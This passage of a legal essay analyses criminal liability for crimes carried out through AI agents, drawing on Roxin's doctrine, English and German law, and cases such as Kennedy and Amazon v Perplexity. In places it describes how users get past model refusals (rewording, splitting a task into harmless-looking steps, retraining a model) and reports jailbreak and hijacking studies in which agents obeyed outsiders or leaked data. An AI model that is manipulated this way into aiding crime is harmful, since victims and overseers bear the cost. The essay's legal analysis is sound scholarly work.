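The user with 500 AI agents has a good deal of control. The user chose the target, can redirect or stop the agents, and can usually read a record of what each one did. Prosecutors in the Katanga case had to reconstruct a chain of command from letters and witnesses' memories. If investigators obtain the user's instructions and the agents' logs, they will have far better evidence of who ordered what and whether the agents carried it out.

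The user does not always have sole control of the AI agents. If the agents run on a developer's servers, the developer can shut all 500 down at once, and it has trained them to refuse some orders whatever the user says. The 2014 trial judgment describes leaders who control at least part of an organisation "effectively and undisturbed". A defence lawyer could argue that nobody has undisturbed control over AI agents that another company can switch off. This argument is weak if the developer never intervened, since the user still steered the attack from start to finish. A user who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware cannot make this argument.

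The AI agents also have a hierarchy, at least in form, because one assigns tasks and the others report back to it. Unlike Roxin's half a dozen criminals, they have no friendships or loyalties on which the group could depend. A ministry or an army exists before a particular leader arrives and can survive that leader's departure, whereas the user may have created the 500 agents this morning, and they may be gone by tonight. This difference probably should not matter. Roxin wanted an organisation with a life of its own because it would work regardless of who its members were, and the group of AI agents does that. The wording of the trial judgment is a more serious obstacle, because it describes an organisation made up of several *persons* who can replace one another, and none of the 500 agents is a person.

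### Are copies interchangeable?

AI agents are more interchangeable than the members of any army, in the sense that a person can start another copy of an agent in seconds, while recruiting and training a soldier takes months.

However, interchangeability matters to the doctrine because it lets a commander overcome refusals. A commander can replace a soldier who has scruples with another who may not. Replacing an AI agent with another copy is less likely to work, because the new copy has the same training as the one that refused.

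Suppose that a commander gives an order to 50 soldiers, who decide independently and each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 refuse is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half of one per cent, so the commander will almost certainly find somebody willing. Now suppose that the order goes to 50 copies of an AI model, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that the model always refuses this order. If it does, all 50 copies refuse, so the chance of 50 refusals is at least 90 per cent. Real AI agents fall between these two cases. Their output is partly random, so one copy may accept an order that another has refused, but their decisions are far from independent.

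If an agent refuses, the user can reword the order, invent an innocent purpose or divide the break-in into steps that each look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, reported that hackers had used the last two methods to make its coding agent carry out attacks. The user can also switch to another developer's model, which is the closest equivalent to replacing a reluctant soldier with a willing one. A user who runs a downloaded model can even retrain it so that it no longer refuses. This resembles the militia that secures obedience through training, except that the militia's training is itself an atrocity.

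Roxin's theory doesn't fit all of these methods. It is for leaders whose subordinates know what they are doing and do it anyway. If each AI agent sees only a harmless-looking step, its human counterpart would be an innocent agent, and a court would not need the theory to hold the leader responsible.

### Is compliance almost automatic?

How often AI agents refuse harmful orders varies widely between models. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 110 harmful multi-step tasks, and variations of them, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents used simulated tools so that nobody was harmed. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-4o about 49 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85 per cent. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a standard piece of text designed to get past refusals, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell to about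 14 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to about 17 per cent.

Changing the model can therefore affect compliance as much as changing the order. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) found a similar gap in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, when it sent models plainly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. The most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, while the American comparison models complied with 8 per cent. The requests asked for answers rather than actions, so the figures don't measure how often an AI agent would complete a crime.

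Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an AI agent will break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their own rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by giving access to private data. Of the participants' 1.8 million attempts, a little over 60,000 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. But when the researchers tested 19 models with a selection of the attacks, nearly all broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Motivated people who kept changing their approach had written the attacks, and some attacks were hidden in material that the AI agent read. An ordinary user who repeats the same order should therefore expect less success.

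Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a current AI agent would behave. The differences between models and the effect of persistence are more likely to hold for newer models. In Köbis and colleagues' delegation experiments, AI models also followed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

Compliance can be almost automatic even with a refusal rate of 50 per cent, because the test is whether the organisation carries out the order, not how often each member agrees. An army can still be certain to carry out a massacre when half its soldiers refuse, if the other half are available. Likewise, a group of 500 AI agents can be certain to carry out an order if the user can quickly find some that will comply.

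Morrison identifies the leader's certainty that somebody will carry out the order as the decisive element in Roxin's theory. A user who has tested a model and knows that it obeys has something like that certainty, but a user who rewrites the order 60 times before an AI agent accepts it does not. An AI agent that accepts the order may still fail to get into the server, but that is a failure of skill rather than obedience.

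So the doctrine's description fits some users and not others. It fits best if the user runs a model retrained to obey, and worst if the AI agents refuse until the user tricks them. This would be a strange way to separate perpetrators from others, because the second user would have less of the control the doctrine requires despite working harder to bring about the crime and ignoring repeated warnings that it is wrong.

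### Why the doctrine is unnecessary for AI agents

Version A does not require drawing that line. Roxin needed a theory because the subordinate who carried out the leader's crime was also guilty. An AI agent cannot be guilty, so no one else's guilt could reduce the user to a lesser role. A user who orders 500 agents to carry out a break-in commits the offence personally, just as if they had used a single tool.

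The best-known criticism of Roxin's theory is that a subordinate cannot be both a responsible adult who freely chose to kill and a mere instrument of somebody else. The 2008 confirmation decision acknowledges the apparent contradiction and answers that the drafters of the Rome Statute accepted it. The contradiction does not arise with AI agents, because nobody has to treat them as responsible. But this does not help the theory, because the contradiction was the only reason for having a special doctrine.

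Teichmann, who treats hijacked computers as tools, reaches the same conclusion from German law. Organisationsherrschaft applies to human organisations whose members are interchangeable. Teichmann argues that the technical regularity of a program is not an organisational structure in the courts' sense. Equating the two would empty an already disputed doctrine of its content. Van den Wyngaert's reasoning fits AI agents even less well, because it treats dominating a human will as the essence of perpetration through another, and a person who commands 500 AI agents dominates no human will.

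Her alternative for human hierarchies does not work for AI agents. She and Morrison would often convict leaders of ordering a crime under article 25(3)(b), which requires a crime that "in fact occurs or is attempted". When an AI agent acts alone, ordering therefore fails for the same reason as instigation.

If the doctrine were applied anyway, the prosecution would have to prove a hierarchy, a sufficient number of AI agents and nearly automatic compliance, none of which it needs to prove against somebody who uses a tool. It would also have to decide how many AI agents make an organisation. A user with one AI agent clearly has no hierarchy, and a user with five may not have one either, but it would be absurd for either to be harder to convict than a user with 500.

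The doctrine would not help in version B either, where the user demands the prices by any means and never mentions a break-in. Although the leader of a large organisation often leaves the details to others, the 2014 trial judgment requires the leader to steer the organisation intentionally towards a crime. Commanding 500 AI agents does not show that the user intended them to commit one. The user's guilt would have to depend on what the user wanted or knew, and the number of AI agents is at most evidence of that.

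### What can still be useful

The idea of real control is useful even where the doctrine does not apply, because more than one person is often involved with a group of AI agents and a court may need to know which of them directed the crime. Katanga's case suggests that the court should look beyond who held a title or provided supplies. For digital attacks, Teichmann proposes asking who chose the target, timing and intensity, who could call the attack off, and who held the encryption keys, the command channel or the switch that would stop the program. In a ransomware attack, the person who holds the key decides whether the victim's files stay locked, even if they played no part in locking them. Such facts can help show who was a perpetrator without anyone having to claim that the computers formed an organisation. Van den Wyngaert would use evidence of discipline in a human organisation in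 much the same way.

Scale can also affect the sentence. Morrison argues that judges should assess a leader's blame at sentencing, based on what the leader did rather than on the legal label. The Court's rules require a sentence to reflect the convicted person's culpability. German judges also consider how an offence was carried out. Someone who uses 500 AI agents to attack 500 companies has usually planned and caused more harm than someone who uses one agent to attack one company, and may have committed many separate offences.

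But the number of AI agents should not by itself increase the sentence. It often reflects a technical choice, since one agent may do the work of 50 by running for longer. If 500 agents attack a rival's server and all find the same price list, the rival loses no more than it would have lost to one. The number of victims, the damage and the effort the user made to get past refusals are better guides to the sentence.

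The doctrine still applies to leaders of human groups that use AI agents. Suppose that the head of a criminal organisation orders a member to break into a company's systems, and the member uses a coding agent to do it. The member is a guilty human perpetrator. If the member could easily be replaced and the organisation carries out such orders almost automatically, the leader can be a perpetrator too, whatever tool the member used.

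Teichmann considers the doctrine most plausible for ransomware groups that work like a business, where a central team supplies the software, holds the keys and handles the payments, and interchangeable partners carry out the attacks. Teichmann is cautious even about these groups, because many are closer to a market than to a hierarchy. The partners buy a service and can take their business elsewhere. Similarly, customers who commit crimes with a rented botnet are not carrying out the orders of the person who rents it to them.

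If a manager at a legitimate company orders an employee to send a coding agent into a competitor's server, the BGH's rule could make the manager a perpetrator alongside the employee, because the rule extends to business organisations. Roxin's version would not, because it requires an organisation that operates outside the law. Under either version, the prosecution would have to show more than an employment contract. An employee who can refuse, complain to the board or resign is in a very different position from a border guard under orders, and if no colleague would carry out the order instead, the manager does not control whether the crime happens.

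AI agents could change that last point. Suppose the employee refuses, but the manager can give the task to an AI agent instead. The refusal no longer prevents the crime, and the employee may know this and give in. By Roxin's reasoning, the manager has more control over the outcome than before, because a substitute is always available. The trial judgment's wording suggests otherwise, since it requires persons who can replace one another. If the AI agent does the task, this disagreement doesn't matter, because the manager has committed the offence with a tool. If the employee gives in, a court would have to decide whether the threat of replacement by a machine makes a human subordinate interchangeable.

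## Who is responsible when other people also shaped or carried out the AI agent's work?

The user is rarely the only person who shapes or carries out an AI agent's work. A developer trained the model, an operator set up the agent, and an outsider may have secretly given it instructions that the user, operator and developer did not want. The agent may also pay strangers to do physical work. Each person's guilt depends on their own conduct and mental state, so convicting one does not protect the others. But other people's involvement can change who counts as a perpetrator and who as an accessory, and therefore what the prosecution must prove.

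### Workers hired by an AI agent

An AI agent with a payment card and the right logins can use online platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork to hire someone to drive a van or enter a building. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform designed for AI agents to hire people. In February 2026 an AI agent advertised there for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Some people post on the site for fun and others call it a scam, so it shows that AI agents can hire people, but not that criminals are using them to do so.

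Krook considers five scenarios. In the first, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme that the user never wanted. In the second, the user orders a crime and gets around the model's safeguards. In the third, nobody can identify the user. In the fourth, several users instruct the same AI agent with no chain of command among them. In the fifth, AI agents recruit other AI agents, which recruit workers.

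A worker in any of these scenarios may have no idea what the work is for. Krook imagines a user who orders a terrorist attack. The AI agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage space, a fourth to find out where a big sporting event will be and a fifth to buy tickets. Each task is lawful by itself. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* adds that such tasks don't trigger alerts. A freelancer who registers a company, for example, passes a background check because the work is legal. Human criminals have always been able to split up a plan like this, but an AI agent can find the workers and write their instructions in minutes.

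The worker's guilt depends on what the worker knows. In England, a person who helps with a crime is an accessory only if they know the essential facts that make it a crime, a rule Krook takes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), but they need not know every detail. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided terrorists to a pub they planned to bomb. He did not know what kind of attack they had planned, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction because he knew a bombing was one of the crimes they might commit. Likewise, a worker who rents a van for an AI agent, knowing that its user wants to rob a bank, can be an accessory without knowing which bank.

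Krook also relies on an older English rule that made people guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they had foreseen that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence that the person intended to help.

Some workers will suspect the truth and prefer not to ask. Krook thinks deliberate ignorance may be enough for guilt, and both English and American courts can treat it as knowledge. In the best-known American case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car with marijuana in a secret compartment across the Mexican border and said he had not known it was there. The US Supreme Court later required that the person believe the fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness isn't enough, so a worker who never wonders why a stranger wants forty photographs of a bank's back door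 doesn't meet this test, but one who wonders and tells the AI agent to leave the reason out of its messages probably does.

### How the user commits a crime through a hired worker

When an AI agent works alone, there are good reasons to call it a tool rather than an innocent agent. But if it deceives a human worker into carrying out the crime, the user can commit the crime through another in the strict sense, because the worker is a person. Suppose the rival in the price-list example keeps its prices only on paper in a folder, and the user orders the AI agent to have the folder stolen. The AI agent hires a courier to fetch the folder from the rival's office, claiming that it belongs to the agent's client. The courier believes this and so is not a thief, but the user is, because the user took the folder through the courier. Coco's objection that an AI system is not a person no longer applies,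 because the innocent agent is the courier.

Innocent agency is more useful for the burglary than it was for the server break-in. A user who uses a coding agent to break into a server has personally caused a computer to do something, and English law requires no more than that. Burglary requires a person to enter a building, which the coding agent cannot do. For the user to be guilty of burglary, the courier's entry has to count as the user's own, and innocent agency allows that.

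The user may not know about the courier. After *R v Michael*, that should not matter in England, but German law requires the user to have controlled the courier. A user who expected the AI agent to trick somebody into fetching the folder has that control. If the user never imagined that a human would be involved, a German court might see the courier as an unexpected part of the events the user set in motion. The court would then have to decide whether the user had committed the theft "themselves".

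Krook writes that a user who merely gives the orders would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. Neither applies if all the workers are deceived. The user cannot be an accessory because there is no guilty perpetrator to help. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a lone user has agreed only with a machine. The prosecution therefore has to rely on perpetration through another.

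The doctrine does not cover every step of a divided plan, because it attributes to the user only conduct that is part of the crime. Buying a backpack is not part of a murder, so the user does not commit murder through the worker who buys one. Somebody still has to carry out the attack. If the police intervene first, prosecutors must rely on attempt or on a preparation offence, such as the British offence of preparing terrorist acts.

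If the courier knows the truth and takes the folder anyway, the courier is a guilty perpetrator and the user is normally an accessory. Coco notes that under international criminal law a person can instigate a crime through an intermediary and with no formal relationship to the perpetrator, as long as the prompting influenced the decision to commit it. The user has then encouraged the courier through the AI agent's offer of payment.

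If a chatbot encourages a crime on its own, its encouragement makes nobody an accessory. In 2021 Jaswant Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a Replika chatbot had sent him messages approving of his plan. Krook thinks that a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. According to Help Net Security, the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced Chail, but noted that he had intended to kill before those conversations.

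Krook assesses the liability of four actors (user, AI agent, developer and worker) in each of the five scenarios. The actor is clearly liable in only one of the twenty combinations. In ten, liability depends on the actor's mental state, and in nine Krook finds no liability. These totals make the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine findings of no liability concern the AI agent itself, which Krook agrees cannot be guilty. A crime also does not need four guilty parties, so if the user orders a robbery, there is no gap even when the developer and every worker are innocent.

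### When a user and an operator are joint perpetrators

People who divide a crime between them can be joint perpetrators, each responsible for the whole. According to Coco, the International Criminal Court requires a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime. The accused must make an essential contribution, without which the plan would have collapsed. They must also have the mental state for the crime, know that the plan will lead to it and know the facts that give them control over the crime.

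Coco applies these conditions to the general who deploys a weapon that mistakes civilians for combatants. Suppose a data analyst hides the weapon's errors and a software engineer overrides its safeguards, both by agreement with the general, who then authorises the strike. All three are joint perpetrators, although only the general gave the order.

An operator can join a user in the same way. Suppose the operator in version A agrees to help take the rival's prices, gives the coding agent a stolen password and switches off the step at which it would ask a human for approval. The two clearly have a common plan, but the operator's contribution is less clearly essential, because the user might have found another operator within an hour. It would be odd to treat a full partner in the crime as a mere helper because AI agents are easy to obtain. A court could avoid this by asking whether the plan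 the two actually made depended on the operator, rather than whether the user could have made a different one.

Under English law, this operator is a perpetrator too, even without a theory of joint control. The Computer Misuse Act also covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to enable unauthorised access, and the operator did that by configuring the coding agent.

A conditional agreement can be criminal. Krook cites *R v Jackson* (1985), in which the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, in the hope that he would get a lighter sentence. This was a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice, even though the court might have acquitted him. Two colleagues who agree that their AI agent should look for the rival's prices lawfully, and break in if that fails, have likewise agreed to commit a crime.

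Most operators and developers have no such agreement. Coco points out that developers may work on a system months or years before anyone uses it, and may know little about how it will be used. Some writers have therefore turned to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its broadest form, members of a common criminal plan are also responsible for a crime outside the plan if it was a natural and foreseeable consequence. If two people agree to steal a price list and their AI agent also wipes the server, the doctrine seems to cover the wiping. Coco is not persuaded, because someone must still have committed the additional crime, and an AI agent that acted without any human's instruction cannot have committed it. The Rome Statute also doesn't mention the doctrine.

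### When an operator or developer is an accessory

In version A, the user is a guilty human perpetrator, so an operator or developer who helped can be an accessory. The usual obstacle to liability is the helper's mental state, and legal systems differ on what the helper must have known or wanted.

According to Just Security, American federal law holds a person responsible for aiding a crime only if they take an active step to further it, with the purpose that it should succeed. Knowing about the crime and failing to stop it is not enough. The Backpage.com prosecution, which did not involve AI, illustrates active help. Staff at the classified advertising site edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and taught advertisers how to get past the site's moderators. The company also limited how many reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two company officers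 pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

The delivery company FedEx had a better defence, because it gave illegal online pharmacies the same service as its other customers. In 2014 prosecutors charged it with drug offences for carrying the pharmacies' medicines. They alleged that officials had warned it several times, and that it had continued even after learning that some of the pharmacies' owners had been arrested and convicted. The judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx had intended the drugs to be distributed illegally, and they dropped the case four days into the trial.

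Just Security uses these cases to suggest that a court examine how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. An operator that configures an AI agent to get past safety filters, or coaches customers in doing so, resembles Backpage, while a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone resembles FedEx. The comparison is useful, but neither case settles the law on AI agents. The charges against the Backpage officers did not technically depend on accessory liability, and the FedEx case ended without a ruling on the company's intent.

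English law requires less. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge clerk gave a lorry driver the ticket he needed to leave, although both knew that the lorry was overloaded. The court held the Coal Board guilty of aiding the driver's offence, even though the Board had no interest in seeing the law broken. An operator who knows that a particular customer is about to break into a server, and still sets up the AI agent for the job, could be guilty in England without wanting the break-in to succeed.

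The International Criminal Court is closer to the American position, because article 25(3)(c) requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough. Coco's intelligence officer, who knew that officials might misuse a profiling system but did not want them to, may therefore be guilty under those tribunals' rules but not under article 25(3)(c). Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who help a group with a common criminal purpose. A supplier who maintains an AI system for such a group, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime, may be responsible even without sharing its aims.

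Knowing only that some customers will misuse a product usually meets none of these standards. Suppose that ten million people use an AI agent and that one in 10,000 uses it for break-ins. The developer can be nearly certain that about 1,000 of its customers are criminals. But it doesn't know who they are, whom they will attack or when, and it gives them only what it gives every other customer. If this were enough, the developer would be an accessory to all of their crimes, and many telephone companies and car manufacturers would be accessories to their own customers' crimes.

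The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media. It held that a provider of generic services does not aid and abet criminals who misuse them unless it consciously and culpably participates in the wrongdoing. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible when other people misuse those tools. He was speaking about digital assets but added that the law is the same for all technologies. His remarks describe how prosecutors intended to use their discretion, and a later administration could change that.

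The operator's position changes if it learns about a particular crime. Suppose a victim reports an attack in progress and identifies the account behind it, but the operator keeps the account running. The operator then has the knowledge that English law requires. In the United States, the prosecution would still have to prove purpose, and an operator that treated this customer like any other would make the FedEx argument.

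An operator's responsibility can also depend on whether they could have stopped the crime. In *du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), an English court upheld a car owner's conviction for driving at a dangerous speed, although it was unclear whether he or his companion had been driving. If he was the passenger, he could have stopped the driver but did not. Krook replies that an AI developer is not in the passenger seat while a user writes a prompt. This is a good answer for a developer whose model runs on somebody else's computer, but a weaker one for an operator whose staff are watching the attack and could end it with one command.

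If guilt depends on knowledge, a company that monitors its AI agents closely is more exposed to criminal liability than one that doesn't, because it learns more. The rule on deliberate ignorance only partly solves this problem. It covers an operator who suspects a particular customer and refuses to investigate, but probably not a company that never built a monitoring system.

### When an outsider hijacks the AI agent

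Sometimes neither the user nor the operator wanted the crime. AI agents read emails, web pages and messages from strangers, and may treat what they read as instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with AI agents for two weeks and encouraged them to make the agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and controlled its permissions.

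Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Others disclosed sensitive information, could be fooled by somebody impersonating the owner, or partly lost control of their systems to an outsider. The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, they refused to help forge an email and recognised one set of malicious instructions that a researcher broadcast to them. The study shows that hijacking is possible in a realistic setting, but not how common it is. The agents had no restrictions on which tools they could use, and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

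Whoever hijacks an AI agent to commit a crime is the perpetrator, even if the agent belongs to someone else, just as a burglar is no less guilty for using the householder's ladder. Coco likewise treats the specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting system as the perpetrator.

It can be harder to decide which offence was committed than who committed it. Suppose that a stranger emails a company's AI agent and asks for its customer list, and the agent sends it. In England, liability would depend on whether the stranger knew that the access was unauthorised. A stranger who pretended to be the owner plainly knew, but one who simply asked might say that they took the reply for permission. The German offence of data espionage also requires the offender to overcome a security measure, and it is doubtful that an AI agent that answers anyone who writes to it counts as one. The prosecution would have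 a stronger case if the agent had been told to keep the list secret and the stranger had tricked it into ignoring that instruction.

If someone hijacks an AI agent and uses it to steal, the agent's owner has normally committed no crime. The owner did not intend the theft or know about it, and carelessly leaving a tool where a thief can find it does not make someone an accessory. A few criminal offences require only negligence, but theft and unauthorised access are not among them. The owner may still have to pay for poor security under data-protection law or through a civil claim.

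An owner who discovers the hijacking and lets it continue is more exposed to criminal liability. Coco argues that a person with a legal duty to stop an AI system can be a perpetrator by omission if they realise what it is doing and deliberately fail to intervene. That duty is difficult to establish because English and American law seldom require people to prevent crimes by strangers. An owner may have one because the danger comes from their own machine, and English courts have long held that a person who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps to address it once they notice it.

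### Who can give an AI agent permission to enter a website?

The cases so far involved clear trespassing, but in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, the agent had the customer's permission to enter and not Amazon's. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in federal court in California in November 2025. Amazon's claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is also the main American criminal statute on hacking, so a ruling on what "without authorization" means could affect prosecutions.

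Perplexity argues that its AI agent acts for the customer and has the same permissions, so a customer who may log in to their own account and buy a kettle may have software do it for them. Amazon argues that it decides who may use its computers, and that Comet hid that an AI agent was visiting by presenting itself as an ordinary browser.

In March 2026 the judge, Maxine Chesney, made a preliminary ruling that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the accounts, but a federal appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

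The ruling follows an earlier decision of the same appeals court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a service that collected people's messages from several social networks, and its customers had given it permission to use their Facebook accounts. The court held that this permission was enough at first, but not after Facebook told Power in writing to stop. It also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

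Perplexity can answer that Power itself entered Facebook's computers, whereas Comet is the customer's own tool. The reasons for calling an AI agent a tool give this argument some force. If the customer shops with a tool, then the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers, and Amazon has let the customer in. But an operator does more than sell a tool when it runs the AI agent partly on its own servers and decides how the agent presents itself to websites.

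*Power Ventures* suggests a sensible division of criminal risk between operators and customers. An operator that continues after a clear written refusal risks prosecution. A customer who has received no such letter and believes they may use their own account as they please is an unlikely defendant, even if the website's terms forbid AI agents. The website's consent also matters in English law, because access is unauthorised unless somebody entitled to control it has consented. To be guilty, the accused must have known that there was no consent.

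None of this helps the AI agent's user in version C. The leaked password belonged to someone else, and neither that person nor the rival had allowed anyone else to use it.

### Tracing each person's share with Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for lawyers to organise the evidence about what a user, an operator and a developer each contributed. They treat the AI agent's design and behaviour as evidence about the people who shaped it. The goals people built into the agent are evidence of their intent. Its ability to predict the results of its actions is evidence of what they could have foreseen. Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

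The results go into a diagram in which each person, company and AI agent is a point. Arrows show who influenced whom, for example by designing a system or writing a prompt. Each arrow gets a weight (heavy, moderate or light in the examples) according to how much that influence contributed to the wrong, judged by the three features.

Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this with an AI agent whose user asks for a report on market trends. The agent starts further AI agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Suppose the developer designed the agent to collect data as fast as possible and gave legal checks a lower priority. Suppose also that the agent's logs contained warnings of probable copyright infringement, and that its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The developer's arrow is then heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent and the user could not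 see the further agents at work. If the user told the agent to ignore a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow becomes heavy too, and the developer's stays heavy because the safeguards were so easy to defeat.

The method directs investigators to records they might otherwise overlook, such as design documents, test reports and the AI agent's own warnings. It also distinguishes a user who bypasses good safeguards from one who makes a mistake because the safeguards are poor. In version A, it would immediately point to the user, and in a hijacking it would require an arrow from the outsider.

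Its weights are less suitable for a criminal trial. Mukherjee and Chang work mainly with civil law, where a court can order one defendant to pay 70 per cent of the damages and another to pay 30 per cent, but a criminal court cannot find someone 70 per cent guilty of burglary. It has to decide whether each accused had the mental state required for a particular offence, and a single weight combines intent, foresight and carelessness, which criminal law treats separately. A developer's arrow could have a large weight solely because of terrible safeguards, which might show negligence but would not make the developer an accessory to a break-in.

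Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about risks that its system had logged, even if nobody had read the logs. That is a reasonable standard for negligence, but for offences that require actual knowledge, an unread warning is only evidence that the developer knew, and weak evidence if the system produces thousands of warnings a day. American courts sometimes add together what different employees knew to convict a company, but they do not convict an individual engineer that way.

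Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge several limits of their method. It does not establish that a person's conduct in fact caused the harm, which has to be proved separately. It may be impossible to trace unexpected behaviour to a particular design choice, and the diagram would have to grow if an AI agent had learned its methods from thousands of others. The method also depends on records. A company that keeps detailed logs gives prosecutors more to use against it than one that keeps none, so Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to make record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems.

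## Does the AI agent's own decision break the link between the person and the harm?

For many offences the prosecution must prove that the accused's conduct caused the harm, a requirement that Mukherjee and Chang's diagram does not show. Murder requires that the accused caused a death, and even the English offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who "causes" a computer to perform a function. A user whose AI agent decided to break into a server may therefore argue that the agent's decision, not the user's request, caused the break-in. This argument usually fails because the rule it relies on applies to people's choices. It is stronger if the AI agent did something that hardly anyone could have expected.

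### Factual and legal causation

Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *R v White* (1910), a man put poison in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure before it could affect her. He had not caused her death, so he was guilty only of attempted murder.

This test rules out very few people. The break-in in version A would not have happened without the developer who built the model, or without the rival, which put its server online. Legal causation is a narrower test. In English law, the accused's conduct must be more than a minimal cause of the harm, and no later event, known as an intervening act, may have displaced it. Harm can have several legal causes, so it is no defence that somebody else contributed more.

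Factual causation is easy to prove in all three versions of the price-list example, because the AI agent would not have accessed the rival's server without the user's request. But the AI agent made at least one decision between the request and the break-in, and the user may argue that this decision was an intervening act.

### The free, deliberate and informed act

Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). It held that a drug supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Criminal law generally assumes that people have free will, and it treats informed adults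 of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions". If such an adult decides to inject a drug, the supplier has not caused the injection.

The Lords relied on *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985), in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created, and the two must not be acting together. The Lords also quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who thought that urging someone to act does not cause the action in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

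Whether the first person foresaw the act makes no difference. Kennedy knew what Bosque would do with the syringe and still did not cause his death.

An act that is not free does not break the link between the person and the harm. In *R v Pagett* (1983), an armed man held his girlfriend in front of him as a shield and shot at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. The officers had fired deliberately, but they were reasonably defending themselves and doing their duty, so their shots did not break the link between Pagett's conduct and her death.

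The courts have found it harder to decide when an act is informed. Benjamin Field admitted pretending to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, in order to inherit from him. Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know that Field wanted him dead. In April 2026 a different panel of the court quashed the conviction, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and there was no evidence that the deception had led him to drink it. If Field had secretly given him the sedative, Farquhar would not have known how dangerous the whisky was, but the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether that happened. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin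 Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had misdirected the jury on causation. Field now faces a retrial.

The same rule applies to people who approve an AI agent's steps. If an operator's employee reads that the agent is about to log in with a stranger's password and clicks "approve", that is a free, deliberate and informed act. It may relieve the user of responsibility if the user knew nothing about the login. An employee who approves after seeing only the question "Continue?" has not made an informed decision.

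### Why an AI agent's choice does not qualify

An AI agent's choice can look free, deliberate and informed. In version C, nobody forces the agent to use the leaked password, and its log may contain a note that the page is for authorised customers only.

But the rule in *Kennedy* rests on respect for responsible people. Holding that Kennedy caused Bosque to inject himself would treat Bosque as something that merely reacts to what others do. An AI agent has no comparable claim to respect because it cannot answer for its choices, so a court wrongs nobody by treating its decision as one step between the user's request and the break-in. The Lords also made exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, deception and mistake. A poisoner remains responsible when a small child hands over the drink, and it would be odd if the poisoner escaped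 responsibility because a computer program handed it over instead.

Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, reach a similar result for German law. They think a machine's decision could break the link between the human and the harm only if we credited the machine with a will of its own, which they did not think possible at the time. Even if that changed, they would let courts convict a negligent human as long as machines cannot be punished, because otherwise the gravest harm might go unpunished.

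That last argument is weaker. Having nobody else to punish is not a reason to convict a particular person, and in *Kennedy* itself nobody was guilty of killing Bosque. The argument from respect for persons avoids this problem and is enough to settle the question for today's AI agents.

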